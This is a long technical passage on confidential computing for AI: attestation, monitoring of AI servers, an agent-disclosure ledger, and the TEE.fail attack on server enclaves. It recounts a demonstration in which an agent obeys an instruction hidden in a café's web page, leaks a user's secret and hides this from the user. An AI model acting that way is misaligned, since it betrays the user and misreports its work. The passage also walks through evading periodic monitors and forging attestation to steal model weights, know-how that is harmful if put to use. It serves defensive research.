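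One solution is to limit the age of the revocation list for each type of action. The mine's policy might look like this:

| Action | Oldest acceptable revocation list |
|---|---|
| Answer questions from the manuals | 30 days |
| Raise a work order | 7 days |
| Change a pump's speed | 1 day |

If the list dated from Sunday evening, the assistant could not change speeds after Monday evening, and an engineer would have to take over. The assistant could still raise work orders based on the false bulletin until the new list arrived. This arrangement fits Microsoft's advice to defer or revalidate risky operations when a site can't provide acceptable evidence. A shorter limit reduces the damage from an unknown revocation but removes functions sooner, which could be dangerous if the mine depended on them.

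Staff could bring in signed updates on a USB drive. The verifier would have to reject any list older than the one it already has, or an attacker could reinstall a list from before the revocation. The verifier would also need a clock that local administrators can't set back.

These limits also matter for systems that start out connected. A Microsoft preview feature moves Azure Local from connected to disconnected management while its workloads keep running. A customer should test the local verifier before switching, because afterwards there may be no quick way to send it a missing certificate.

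### Recording what leaves the machine

A mediator can't catch every harmful action in advance, but a complete record lets users find some of them afterwards. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) describes CORDE, an agent service built on this principle. Before user data can leave the confidential virtual machine, the service must "declare" it by recording the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log the user can read.

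In a demonstration, a user gave the agent a secret reference number and asked it not to send the number to outside services. The user later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to open a second web address that included the number, and not to mention doing so. The agent followed the instruction and reported only the opening hours. The log showed the request, including the number.

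CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but it gave the user proof. A second agent inside the protected machine then investigated the saved conversation. Its report to the service provider identified the web page's instruction as the cause and left out the secret.

Each outside request goes through three steps:

1. The agent's software sends a declaration to a ledger, a logging service in a separate TEE.
2. The ledger stores the declaration permanently and confirms it.
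3. The agent's software sends the request to the outside service. Without a confirmation, it sends nothing.

Users check the inference service, which runs the agent and the model, before they send any data. The service's evidence must also identify the right ledger.

| | Inference service | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Agent software, the vLLM inference server and an attestation proxy | Logging software and an attestation proxy |
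| Container settings that attestation covers | Hashes of the container images, startup commands and attached storage | Hashes of the image layers, startup settings and mandatory encryption of writable storage |
| Further checks | Model files and GPU | A key pair that identifies this particular ledger |

Attestation also covers the virtual machine's image. The model files arrive separately, so Shiina and colleagues put the expected hashes of the weights, tokenizer and configuration inside the container image. The evidence reaches the weights through a chain:

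processor's report → container settings → container image → hashes of the model files

A loading program compares the downloaded files with these hashes before vLLM can open them. To change the model, the provider would have to change the container image, and users would see a different measurement.

As with Apple's log, a dishonest provider could keep two ledgers that both pass attestation and show the user the one that doesn't record the leak. To prevent this, each ledger creates its own key pair, and the inference service reports which ledger key it uses. Users accept only records with a signature that traces back to that key.

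The ledger numbers each user's declarations so that the provider can't leave out a record without the user noticing. When a user asks for the log, the ledger signs the latest number together with the user's nonce. If the latest number is 19 and record 13 is missing, the user's software reports an error.

### What the logging costs

Shiina and colleagues ran CORDE in Azure with the open model Qwen3-32B on an H100. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent works with imitations of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The agent attempted the same 723 tasks with and without declarations.

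| | Without declarations | With declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 s | 154.34 s |
| Tasks completed | 96 | 96 |
| Tool calls per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |

The increase is 0.44%. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, and an average of 18.54 declarations per task added about 0.8 seconds. The percentage is small because the model was slow. If a faster model made the same calls in 10 seconds, the declarations would add about 8%.

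The agent completed only 13% of the tasks, but its model requests, tool calls and final answers were the same in both runs, so the logging didn't cause the failures. All 13,402 tool requests that the outside services received matched a declaration, including the tool's name and arguments. When Shiina and colleagues deliberately made the ledger fail, the agent's software didn't send the requests.

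The ledger could store about 880 declarations per second. At the benchmark's rate of 0.12 declarations per second for each task, it would support roughly 7,300 tasks at once.

These tests don't prove that data can't leave without being declared. A program analyses the agent's code for hidden outputs, and it took under eight minutes to trace 184 lines of that code into the libraries they use. It doesn't analyse vLLM or the code that connects to it, so users have to trust that vLLM keeps their data inside the machine or have someone review vLLM.

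Users also have to read the log. Someone who gave the agent 20 such tasks a day would receive about 370 entries. Software could search them for known secrets but might miss a secret in encoded form. Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider won't hide data this way, because the record would remain as evidence against it. An outside attacker who plants instructions on a web page doesn't have a provider's reputation to protect. Against that attacker, a mediator that restricts the addresses the agent can contact would be more useful than a log, and a service could use both.

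### Letting the service check its own GPU

In CORDE, a program inside the attested virtual machine, rather than the user, checks the GPU. It confirms that the GPU is in its confidential mode and that its attestation is valid, and vLLM starts only if these checks succeed. The processor's evidence covers this program, so users who trust the program can rely on its decision.

This makes the users' software simpler. It doesn't need NVIDIA's certificates or reference values, or an update when the provider installs a new type of GPU. Users also can't check the GPU but forget to check the processor.

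Other designs give the GPU's evidence to a verifier outside the machine. In *C8s* (2026), an architecture for confidential Kubernetes, a server includes the GPU's evidence in its combined report, and a verification service checks that evidence alongside the processor's measurement. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a design that binds the GPU's report into the data field of the Intel processor's report, so one signature covers both.

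| | CORDE's internal check | GPU evidence for an outside verifier |
|---|---|---|
| What users need | The processor's evidence and a reviewed checking program | Evidence and reference values for both, or a verifier they trust |
| Who decides which GPU firmware is acceptable | The provider, through the checking program | The outside verifier |
| If the checking program has a bug | An unsafe GPU can pass unnoticed | The verifier may still catch it |
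| If a flaw appears after startup | The service can keep running until someone restarts it or repeats the check | The verifier can ask for new evidence and refuse it |

The additional trust is smaller than it may seem, because even with a separate GPU report, users would depend on the virtual machine's software to send their prompts to the right GPU.

Users lose a second check and the ability to set their own rules. A clinic that wanted to reject a firmware version would have to persuade the provider to change the checking program, then approve the program's new measurement. CORDE could keep the simple check for most users and offer the GPU's signed report, with a fresh nonce, to those who want to examine it or save it for an audit.

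## MITRE's framework: one verdict for four audiences

CORDE's provider decides for all its users which GPUs are acceptable, and the users see only the outcome. The attestation framework by Spina and colleagues is probably the most detailed proposal yet on which party should see which evidence.

MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* is still a draft. MITRE (2026) released version 0.9.6, dated May 2026, on 16 July and accepted comments until 31 August. It says a revision will follow, but no final version had appeared by early December.

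Two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary, co-wrote the draft, and the University of Kansas collaborated on the project. Both companies sell products of the kind the framework calls for. Fr0ntierX has a confidential-computing platform, and Invary makes software that checks a running operating system kernel. MITRE's *Threat Model* (2026) acknowledges that the working group has not yet tested the proposed defences on a reference implementation.

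### Three layers of evidence

| Layer | Question | Examples of evidence | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this a genuine TEE with good firmware? | The processor's signed report, firmware versions, debug status | Pass, fail |
| Image | Is the loaded software what the parties approved? | Container hashes, signatures, a log of programs loaded at startup | Pass, fail |
| Runtime | Is the software still intact and behaving as expected? | Hashes of kernel tables, new processes, network connections | Pass, alert, fail |

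GPUs get a separate platform verdict, under the all-or-nothing rule described earlier.

At the image layer, the platform vendor sets the reference values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring software, and a tenant can't override them. If a contractor's administrator added a doctored kernel to the approved list, the machine would still fail the check. NVIDIA's key-release flow had no such protection against whoever registers the reference values. However, MITRE's framework requires every party to trust the platform vendor's list.

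### Gathering and judging

One program gathers the evidence and another, the appraiser, evaluates it. Both normally run inside the TEE, and only a signed result leaves. A kernel check can involve gigabytes of memory, which is impractical to send out every minute. The raw evidence also reveals which programs are running. Evaluating it inside the TEE makes it harder for the host to tamper with the result.

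The drawback is that the appraiser runs on the machine it checks. In an ordinary container, it shares a kernel with the software it checks, so an intruder who controls the kernel could falsify the verdict. On AMD processors the appraiser can instead run at a higher privilege level than the guest's kernel, which is much safer. Spina and colleagues allow both, so a relying party should find out which is in use. They also recommend measuring the appraiser's own policy, because a badly configured appraiser could sign false passes.

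### From layer verdicts to an overall result

The runtime layer has two parts in the decision table, one for the kernel and one for applications. These are four of its seven rows:

| Platform | GPU | Image | Kernel | Application | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass or n/a | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Pass | Pass or n/a | Pass | Pass | Alert | Alert |
| Pass | Pass or n/a | Pass | Fail | Any | Fail |
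| Pass | Pass or n/a | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

In the other three rows, a failure of the platform, a GPU or the image fails the machine regardless of the other columns.

Suppose the hospital's record-summarising program contacts a time server that isn't on its list of permitted addresses. The application check is in "learn mode", which records unexpected behaviour without acting on it. Every other check passes, so the overall result is an alert. The machine keeps its keys, and the contractor that runs the program can add the address to the list or investigate. If the contractor later turns on enforcement, the same connection could produce a fail.

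Now suppose an intruder exploits a kernel flaw to change the system call table, which tells the kernel where to find the code for tasks such as reading a file. The change sends a hidden program a copy of every file the summariser reads. The platform and image checks still pass, because nothing measured at startup has changed. But the hash of the table no longer matches, so the kernel check fails and the machine loses its keys, regardless of the application check's result. A corrupt kernel could also hide the extra program from the application check. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed virtual machine instead of repairing it.

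Parties can set policies for the individual layers but can't change how the verdicts combine. A layer that a deployment doesn't use counts as "not applicable" and doesn't affect the result. A machine can therefore pass even if nobody has checked its runtime. A relying party has to look at what the pass covers, as with "affirming" in the Azure format.

### Checking every minute

A check at boot would miss an intruder who broke in later until someone restarted the machine, and the restart might erase the traces. The framework collects runtime evidence every 60 seconds by default. Operators can change the interval, and a relying party can ask for an immediate check. If the machine stops reporting, it loses its trusted status. The recommended limit is two intervals, or 120 seconds by default.

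In the minute between checks, an intruder with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can still copy 7.5 GB, which is about 5% of a 140 GB model or 3.75 million patient summaries of two kilobytes each. Minute-by-minute checks therefore protect a large model much better than they protect records. For records, the list of permitted connections is more useful, because the monitoring software can block an unlisted connection immediately.

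An intruder can also avoid detection by acting between scheduled checks. Thomas and colleagues, three of whom also worked on MITRE's draft, describe attestation as a game in which the attacker may corrupt a component and then restore it before the next measurement. If the checks ran exactly a minute apart, an intruder who needed 50 seconds could restore the kernel before each one. Checks at unpredictable times would make this riskier for the intruder.

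Some changes escape the basic checks, however often the checks run. Linux has debugging features that can redirect kernel functions without altering the system call table or the list of loaded modules. Implementers who don't check for these redirections have to disclose the gap. An attack that changes only data, such as a flag that marks someone as an administrator, may go undetected. The framework also has no check that rereads the weights once they are in GPU memory, where Eclypsium altered them.

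Thomas and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 1.3% from their own layered attestation on a Linux computer that filtered email between two networks. This suggests that such checks can add little overhead, but the result may not apply to an AI server with several GPUs, which is a very different machine.

### What each audience sees

Spina and colleagues divide the users of attestation into four audiences.

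| Audience | Question | Evidence it sees | Evidence withheld | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Do my machines run good firmware? | Hardware reports and firmware versions | The software inside the TEE and the overall verdict | Repair or update machines |
| Infrastructure tenant | Is my virtual machine running on genuine hardware? | Hardware report, firmware versions, virtual machine's hash, overall verdict | Containers, GPU report, runtime evidence | Refuse keys to the virtual machine |
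| Application operator | Are my containers and models unmodified and behaving normally? | Nearly everything, including the GPU report | The provider's fleet records and other tenants' software | Refuse keys, block traffic, raise alarms |
| End user | Is this service genuine, and is it still healthy? | Hardware evidence tied to the connection, firmware summary, current status | Software hashes and raw runtime evidence | Continue or disconnect |

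The cloud provider's row resembles Google's checks on its own fleet. In the infrastructure tenant's row, a tenant that rents a GPU machine can control the keys but, oddly, doesn't see the GPU's report.

The end user's evidence depends on an encrypted connection that runs all the way to the TEE. Spina and colleagues estimate that most real deployments decrypt the traffic earlier, at a load balancer. One remedy is a second layer of encryption inside the connection, which Cohere provides with OHTTP. Even an unbroken connection may not be enough. A team at TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding evidence to connections and found that none prevented relay attacks, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

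### Where the publisher, integrator and customer fit

Of the four audiences, MITRE's framework fits the integrator best. The hospital's contractor is an application operator, so it sees the evidence it needs about the containers, model and prompts it assembled.

The customer fits MITRE's four audiences less well. A clinic that uses a hosted service is an end user, but it wants to know more than whether the service is healthy. In MITRE's visibility table, end users don't see software hashes, so the clinic couldn't compare them with an approved policy, as Cohere's proxy does, or refuse a version its auditor hadn't reviewed.

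The hospital with its own machine room would be the provider, the infrastructure tenant and the end user at once. MITRE leaves physical attacks out of scope because the cloud provider's physical security should deal with them. That assumption doesn't hold here, because the publisher is worried about the people who control the machine room.

The model publisher has no separate role and appears in the AI controls only as the owner of a signing key. (The role the draft calls "Publisher" is the program that sends out verdicts.) Before releasing its weights, the publisher needs the software hashes, the GPU report and the list of permitted connections, most of which only the application operator sees.

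Making the publisher an application operator wouldn't fully solve this. The application operator writes the rules for normal behaviour, and in the hospital the contractor has that role. If the contractor's rules allowed connections to its own storage server, the weights could be sent there while the machine kept passing. The publisher needs to have a say in the rules as well as see the evidence.

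The publisher has a clearer role in Google's Confidential Space, a service for running programs on sensitive data. Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* describes an exercise in which one company owns a model and publishes the program that runs it, so the publisher has an explicit interest in the model. Another company, which the owner doesn't trust, runs the program on its own data.

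### Who stands behind the evidence

The framework distinguishes three kinds of "trust anchor" for evidence, depending on whom the relying party has to trust.

| Trust anchor | Whom the relying party trusts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon maker only | The chip maker's certificates | A customer checks an AMD report with its own program |
| Cloud provider's service | The chip maker's certificates and the cloud provider | Google checks the report and signs a result |
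| Hardware vendor's service | The chip maker, both for its certificates and for running the service | NVIDIA's online service checks a GPU report |

A relying party then takes one of three stances. A "provider-inclusive" party accepts all three anchors, a "provider-limited" party chooses which services it accepts, and a "provider-independent" party accepts only the silicon maker's certificates. By default, cloud providers and infrastructure tenants are provider-inclusive, and application operators are provider-limited. End users default to provider-independent because they usually haven't chosen the cloud provider.

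The strictest stance protects against a verification service that someone has hacked or that a government has forced to approve a bad machine. It doesn't protect against a problem with the chip maker's signing keys, because those are the only thing left to trust.

For AI, the strictest stance is hard to use. MITRE's *Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026) notes that managed cloud services don't yet offer a silicon-only path for GPUs. An end user with the default stance therefore can't get acceptable GPU evidence from a model hosted on one of these services. Even Intel's local copy of the GPU verifier depends on NVIDIA's services.

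The same document marks hardware vendors' services as "not applicable" to processors. That looks like a mistake, because Google Cloud lets customers have Intel's service check Intel processors when the company that runs the infrastructure shouldn't also judge it. Cohere's Intel machines depend on the same service.

### Controls for models and documents

Spina and colleagues put their AI controls into the image and runtime layers instead of adding a fourth layer.

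MITRE's framework would verify the weights during decryption. Hashing a large model at boot is slow, as Kliukovkin's test showed, so the framework uses authenticated encryption, which stores a short tag with the encrypted file. The tag depends on the key and on every bit of the file. The machine has to decrypt the file anyway, so it recalculates the tag as it does so and rejects the file if the two tags differ.

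Spina and colleagues consider this equivalent to hashing, but the tag proves only that someone with the key produced the file. An old version that the publisher encrypted with the same key could still pass, just as an old signed version could. The framework therefore also calls for signing the model's files and recording the file's hash, so that a verifier can compare it with the approved version's. Open models usually arrive unencrypted, so a contractor would have to encrypt them first or use a hash tree like Tinfoil's.

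For retrieval, the framework requires a signed list of approved sources, which can contain database addresses or hashes of document collections. The monitoring software blocks or reports connections to anything else. At the factory with the poisoned bulletin, the choice between addresses and hashes would matter:

- If the list contained the manufacturer's address, the false bulletin would pass because it came from the right server.
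- If it contained a hash of the approved documents, the new bulletin would cause a mismatch. So would every genuine bulletin, so someone would have to review each one.

The framework also hashes guardrail files, such as system prompts and content filters, when the software loads them. Spina and colleagues advise keeping guardrails in separate files so that a change can be traced to a specific file. If the guardrails are in the program's source code, a change alters the hash of the whole container and is harder to locate.

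These hashes don't cover everything that runs. Much AI software is written in Python, which can load or generate code while it is running, and Linux's standard measuring tool may miss that code. The program's behavior therefore also has to be monitored at runtime.

The framework leaves model drift, a gradual change in a model's outputs, to outside tools. An operator can feed warnings from those tools into the runtime layer, but a later revision will define the format for that evidence. The framework does not cover prompt injection or poisoned training data.

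### Testing the single verdict

Spina and colleagues write that each machine has one overall verdict, which is "singular and authoritative". The audiences see different amounts of the evidence behind it but don't compute their own verdicts. In the next part of the draft, however, they write that a party's stance changes which evidence is acceptable "when composing the trust verdict".

These statements conflict when one party rejects evidence that another accepts. Suppose the clinic uses a service on a rented GPU machine. The processor's report is available directly from the chip, but the GPU's evidence comes through NVIDIA's service, which finds unapproved firmware. MITRE's guidance is that a provider-independent party treats GPU evidence from such a service as "not applicable". The decision table then gives two results:

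| | Application operator, accepts NVIDIA's service | Clinic, accepts silicon makers only |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Pass | Pass |
| GPU | Fail | N/a |
| Image and runtime | Pass | Pass |
| Overall | Fail | Pass |

The clinic has the stricter stance but passes a machine that the more lenient party rejects. The working group probably didn't intend this. In the main draft, "not applicable" describes a machine that has no GPU and doesn't need one. The draft doesn't specify what should happen when a GPU is present but its evidence is unacceptable.

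Treating unacceptable evidence as a failure would be safer, but it wouldn't restore the single verdict. If the GPU's firmware were fine, the operator's check would pass and the clinic's would fail. The clinic would also have to reject every GPU service on clouds without a direct path.

In this example, the operator's failing verdict would protect the clinic too, because the machine loses its keys, so the working group could reply that this verdict is the authoritative one. But the clinic would then depend on NVIDIA's service after all, and if someone forced that service to approve a bad GPU, the clinic would have no verdict of its own.

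MITRE's compliance guidance also suggests giving several verdicts rather than one. The framework can issue signed statements that a machine meets a specific security requirement, although these cover only about 21 of the 110 requirements in one American defence standard. MITRE's *Compliance Control Mapping Methodology* (2026) requires each statement to record the stance behind it, because some requirements can be met only with evidence that is independent of the cloud provider. The same machine can therefore meet a requirement under one stance but not under another.

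Both claims can hold if the single verdict covers only what the appraiser found, such as whether a signature was valid or a hash matched. Each party would then decide separately whether those findings are enough. Birkholz and colleagues described this division between verifier and relying party. Google Cloud also uses it, with different owners for the verifier's policy and the relying party's.

### A policy for each party

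Google's *Secure shared data in use with Confidential Space* shows how separate policies work. Two fictional banks let a program analyse their customers' data inside a TEE. A verification service issues a signed token that describes the program and its environment. Each bank checks the token against its own conditions before granting access to its data, so the banks don't need to agree on what counts as a pass.

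The same arrangement would suit the hospital:

| Party | What it releases | Its own conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The key to the weights | Approved serving program, up-to-date GPU firmware, no route for exporting weights |
| Contractor | Credentials for its tools | Approved prompts and tool descriptions |
| Hospital | Patient records | A version that its auditor has reviewed |

If the publisher approved a new serving program on Monday and the auditor finished its review on Thursday, the publisher could release its key on Monday while the hospital withheld its records until Thursday. Each party can protect its own asset without persuading the others. But the system can't start work until the slowest party approves it, and three organisations have to keep their policies up to date.

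The four audiences could share a verification service instead of each running their own verifier. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025) describes multi-tenant services in which each tenant defines its own assessment policy.

MITRE's single verdict communicates failures better than separate policies do, because a fail cancels every outstanding compliance statement for the machine at once. With separate policies, the hospital might keep sending records to a machine that the publisher had already rejected. But Thomas and colleagues warn that a single opaque value becomes unmanageable when people update components at different times.

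A combination would probably serve all three parties best. The appraiser would report each layer's result and its trust anchor. A confirmed failure would stop all three parties; otherwise, each would apply its own conditions and refuse if evidence was missing. The framework already requires implementations to disclose the trust anchor for each piece of evidence. It would also need to give the publisher and the customer the software hashes that it now reserves for others, because neither can apply a rule about a program it can't identify.

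## TEE.fail: forged hardware evidence and what each party loses

The publisher, the contractor and the hospital would all base their policies on a report the processor signs, so all three policies fail if someone steals the signing key. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and four colleagues, mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, disclosed a cheap way to steal it. *TEE.fail* describes how they put an interposer, a device that records passing data, between a server's processor and its memory.

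The attack requires physical access to the server but no laboratory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 and bought parts second-hand. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 server processors. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors.

Two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used interposers. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that they worked only with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works with the DDR5 memory in current servers.

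### Why repeatable encryption leaks

The interposer records only encrypted data. The weakness is that the processor encrypts the same value at the same memory address in the same way every time. Suppose a program repeatedly stores the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address:

| Time | Value the program stores | What the observer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 7C |
| 2 | No | E1 |
| 3 | Yes | 7C |
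| 4 | Yes | 7C |

The observer can't decrypt 7C but can tell that the first, third and fourth answers are the same. If the observer learns the first answer from another source, they also know the third and fourth. With enough known values, the observer can build a dictionary that translates encrypted values into readable ones.

This works only for data with few possible values. A block of model weights has far too many possible values for such a dictionary, so the method wouldn't directly reveal a whole model. A signing key is more exposed because the signing program repeatedly reads from a small table, and a few bits of the key determine which entry it reads. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key by observing a single signing operation.

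Intel's older SGX processors for PCs didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 MB of memory, while the server versions protect up to a terabyte. To make each encryption different, the processor typically has to store a counter for each block of memory. With an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block, 512 MB of memory would need 64 MB of counters, and a terabyte would need about 125 GB.

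### Forged reports from up-to-date machines

Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on one Intel program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave. Intel certifies the enclave's key, which certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the enclave's key, used it to certify their own signing key, and could then sign any report they liked on any computer.

The machines attacked in TEE.fail had Intel's best rating, "UpToDate", so a publisher that required the latest security patches would still have accepted the forgeries. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes one forged report that passed verification with nonsensical measurements, but a real attacker would copy the approved ones.

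On AMD, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a newer feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software. They don't describe forging AMD's attestation reports, so the demonstrated loss is limited to secrets inside the virtual machine. On Intel, the attack exposed such secrets and also allowed attestation evidence to be forged.

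Protecting only the attestation keys wouldn't be enough on Intel either. In an attack on Secret, a blockchain network that runs on SGX, the researchers took the application's own private key from its enclave without attacking Intel's attestation programs. They used it to get the master key that all the network's validators share.

### From one stolen key to the whole stack

Suppose an administrator at the hospital extracts the Intel key from the server the publisher has licensed. The publisher's key broker runs all its usual checks.

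1. The administrator starts an ordinary program outside any TEE and creates a temporary key pair.
2. The broker sends a nonce.
3. The administrator writes a processor report that contains the nonce, the approved measurements and the temporary public key, then signs it with the forged credentials.
4. The broker follows the certificates back to Intel and accepts the report.
5. The administrator obtains a report from a genuine GPU in confidential mode, possibly in another server. NVIDIA's service correctly approves it.
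6. The broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it.
7. The administrator decrypts the key, then the weights, and copies them.

NVIDIA's keys remain intact, and the GPU's report is true, but the publisher wrongly concludes that this GPU is running the publisher's workload.

| The publisher's conclusion | What it depends on | After the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| The host can't read the program's memory | The processor's signature | False |
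| The approved program is running | Measurements in the processor's report | False, because the administrator copied them |
| A genuine GPU signed its report | NVIDIA's certificates | True |
| The weights go only to that GPU | The measured driver and guest software | Unsupported |
| The server loaded the approved weights and prompts | Hashes that the measured software checks | Unsupported |
| Only the protected virtual machine can open the model's key | The public key in the processor's report | False |

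The binding between processor and GPU doesn't prevent this, because it depends on guest software that the administrator has replaced. *C8s* describes the same dependence in NVIDIA's design, where a GPU in confidential mode has to be paired with a confidential-computing processor, which is the trust anchor for attestation.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the GPU part of the attack on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running containers in TDX. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection.

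### Weights in the customer's own building

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE separates the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. A TEE.fail attacker needs only to run the chip, so how serious the attack is for a relying party depends mostly on who holds the machine and what that person would gain from an attack.

The publisher whose weights are stored at the hospital is in the worst position. The Ritual engineer estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes, and the encrypted weights are already on the hospital's disks, so an attacker needs only the model's key. The device costs $1,000, a small expense when a stolen model may be worth millions.

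The policy's requirement that the machine be one of the two licensed servers still offers some protection, because Intel's evidence identifies the individual processor. Someone who extracted a key from their own server would have a certificate for the wrong processor, and the broker could refuse it. The requirement doesn't protect against the hospital's own staff, who can attack a licensed server.

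Withdrawing access can't undo the theft either. Until the hardware changes, a publisher should treat weights on a customer's premises as protected against malware and remote intruders, but not against a determined owner of the hardware. To guard against that owner, the publisher has to rely on contracts, audits and the choice of customer.

### A customer of a large cloud

The clinic that uses a hosted service is much safer if the service really runs in a large cloud. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres, so an outsider can't easily reach a server there. An insider would have to bring in the equipment, fit it to a live server and retrieve the data without a colleague noticing.

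An attacker with a forged report also needs the clinic's traffic. Cohere, its cloud provider or an intruder who controls the network could redirect requests to a false machine. A false machine could also join the group that shares Cohere's key, causing the same kind of loss as the leak of Secret's master key.

The clinic can't confirm the location from an ordinary Intel report. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and the Ritual engineer points out that anyone could run it on a server in a basement and get matching measurements. On Azure, the virtual TPM has a certificate from Microsoft. If the clinic's proxy checks that certificate, a forger needs a signature from Azure as well as one from the chip.

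A cloud provider might be able to attack its own customers without an interposer. In an attack called BadAML, the host supplies hardware-description tables containing code, and the guest's kernel runs that code with access to encrypted memory. According to the Ritual engineer's review, Google publishes no signed reference values for these tables. A government order would also be easier to keep secret than sending a technician to modify the hardware. The clinic is therefore protected partly by the provider's commercial interests, since one whistleblower could cost the provider far more than the data is worth.

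### Signatures that don't depend on a TEE

The contractor loses the least because it checks a model's signature on its own computer, and a forged Intel report can't make an altered file match the signed manifest. But if the hospital forged the server's evidence, the contractor could no longer tell whether the server had loaded the signed files.

Some of the contractor's other evidence does come from TEEs. A record of a training job, a quantised copy or a test score is only as trustworthy as the machine that signed it. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way to check proprietary software without disclosing it. Because of TEE.fail, it recommends running the checking service on a host with no interest in the outcome, such as a cloud provider. A developer that hosted the service could forge certificates for its own product, and the other side could steal the developer's code if it were the host.

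A publisher's signing key is also safer in a hardware security module the publisher controls than in a confidential virtual machine on somebody else's premises. The AMD experiment recovered a signing key from inside a confidential virtual machine. Anyone who stole a publisher's key this way could sign altered models in the publisher's name, and those models would pass every contractor's check.

### Outside the stated protection

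Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks like TEE.fail out of scope. Intel says the research doesn't change its position, and AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

The chip makers had excluded these attacks before the researchers published, so customers had some warning. But Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, even though many applications use them specifically to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks, for example, let anyone with a valid attestation join from anywhere.

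ANSSI's caution about physical attacks proved a better guide for buyers than the Confidential Computing Consortium's expectation that TEEs would stop the simple ones. TEE.fail is a physical attack that intercepts the memory bus, and hobbyists can afford it.

### Evidence of where a machine is

Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with a microcode update. Most remedies therefore depend on showing that a machine is somewhere an attacker can't reach.

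Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, add a second signature from the cloud provider. When a confidential virtual machine starts, both the Intel processor and a TPM record the startup. The provider certifies the TPM's key. A verifier checks both signatures and compares the two records:

| Part of the startup | Intel's record | TPM registers |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | MRTD | 0 |
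| Firmware settings | RTMR 0 | 1 and 7 |
| Kernel and startup options | RTMR 1 | 2 to 5 |
| Applications | RTMR 2 | 8 to 15 |

An attacker with a stolen Intel key could copy the right values into the first report but couldn't produce the provider's signature on the second. The attacker might try to get that signature by renting a cloud machine, so the design also ties the TPM's key to the measured host software and links both reports to one physical server.

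Rezabek and colleagues built this on Intel servers in Google's cloud. It doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which has no equivalent of Intel's registers for software that loads after launch. It also assumes that the provider won't attack its own machines, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh the gain. That is a reasonable assumption about a large cloud provider, but not about a hospital that runs the model on its own servers and wants a free copy.

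Intel's own proposal is simpler. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. A publisher could then accept only servers that belong to Microsoft or Google. If someone stole a platform's key, the owner could reset the platform, giving it a new identity and invalidating the old statement.

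Somebody has to inspect the site of a server outside a large cloud. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests an independent certifier that checks for tampered hardware and requires sensors to detect intruders, and cites Apple as an example. The hospital could keep the server in a sealed cabinet whose alarm reports to the publisher. A thief could still defeat the seal, but would need more than the 15 minutes between two rounds of the night staff.

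### Revocation, restricted access and new hardware

Intel can revoke a stolen key's certificate only if it learns of the theft, and an administrator who stole a key to copy weights would have no reason to report it. Intel also can't sensibly revoke every vulnerable processor, since that would shut down honest operators' deployments too. Even when a theft is known, the recovery procedure isn't obvious to operators. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's user forum, Elod asked how long it takes before verifiers reject a stolen key, and whether a physical audit and a lock could be part of the recovery.

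Blockchain networks reacted fastest, by restricting who may join. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response either already had controls beyond attestation or added them. Secret now admits machines in Azure automatically, because Microsoft's signature confirms their location, but requires approval for others. A publisher with a few dozen business customers can restrict access more easily, because it already knows their names and could list their processors.

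The lasting solution is memory encryption that works at server scale and gives a different result each time it encrypts the same data. Chuang and colleagues say this needs more research. The Ritual engineer describes projects to build open hardware that resists physical attack, but expects them to take years.

The remedies had reached these stages in 2026:

| Remedy | Status | Value for weights in the hospital |
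|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's signature | Available on Azure, but missing from Google's ordinary Intel machines in the first half of the year | None, because the server isn't in a cloud |
| Intel's ownership statements | Still a draft in July | Confirms that the hospital owns the server, which the publisher already knows |
| Proof of Cloud alliance, a separate project with the same name as the paper | People vouch for individual machines, but the planned TPM checks and continuous monitoring weren't in use in the first half of the year | Some, if the site stays secure between visits |
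| Lists of approved operators or processors | In use in several blockchain networks | Excludes strangers, but not the hospital's staff |
| Memory encryption that varies | No fix for current processors | Would remove this weakness |

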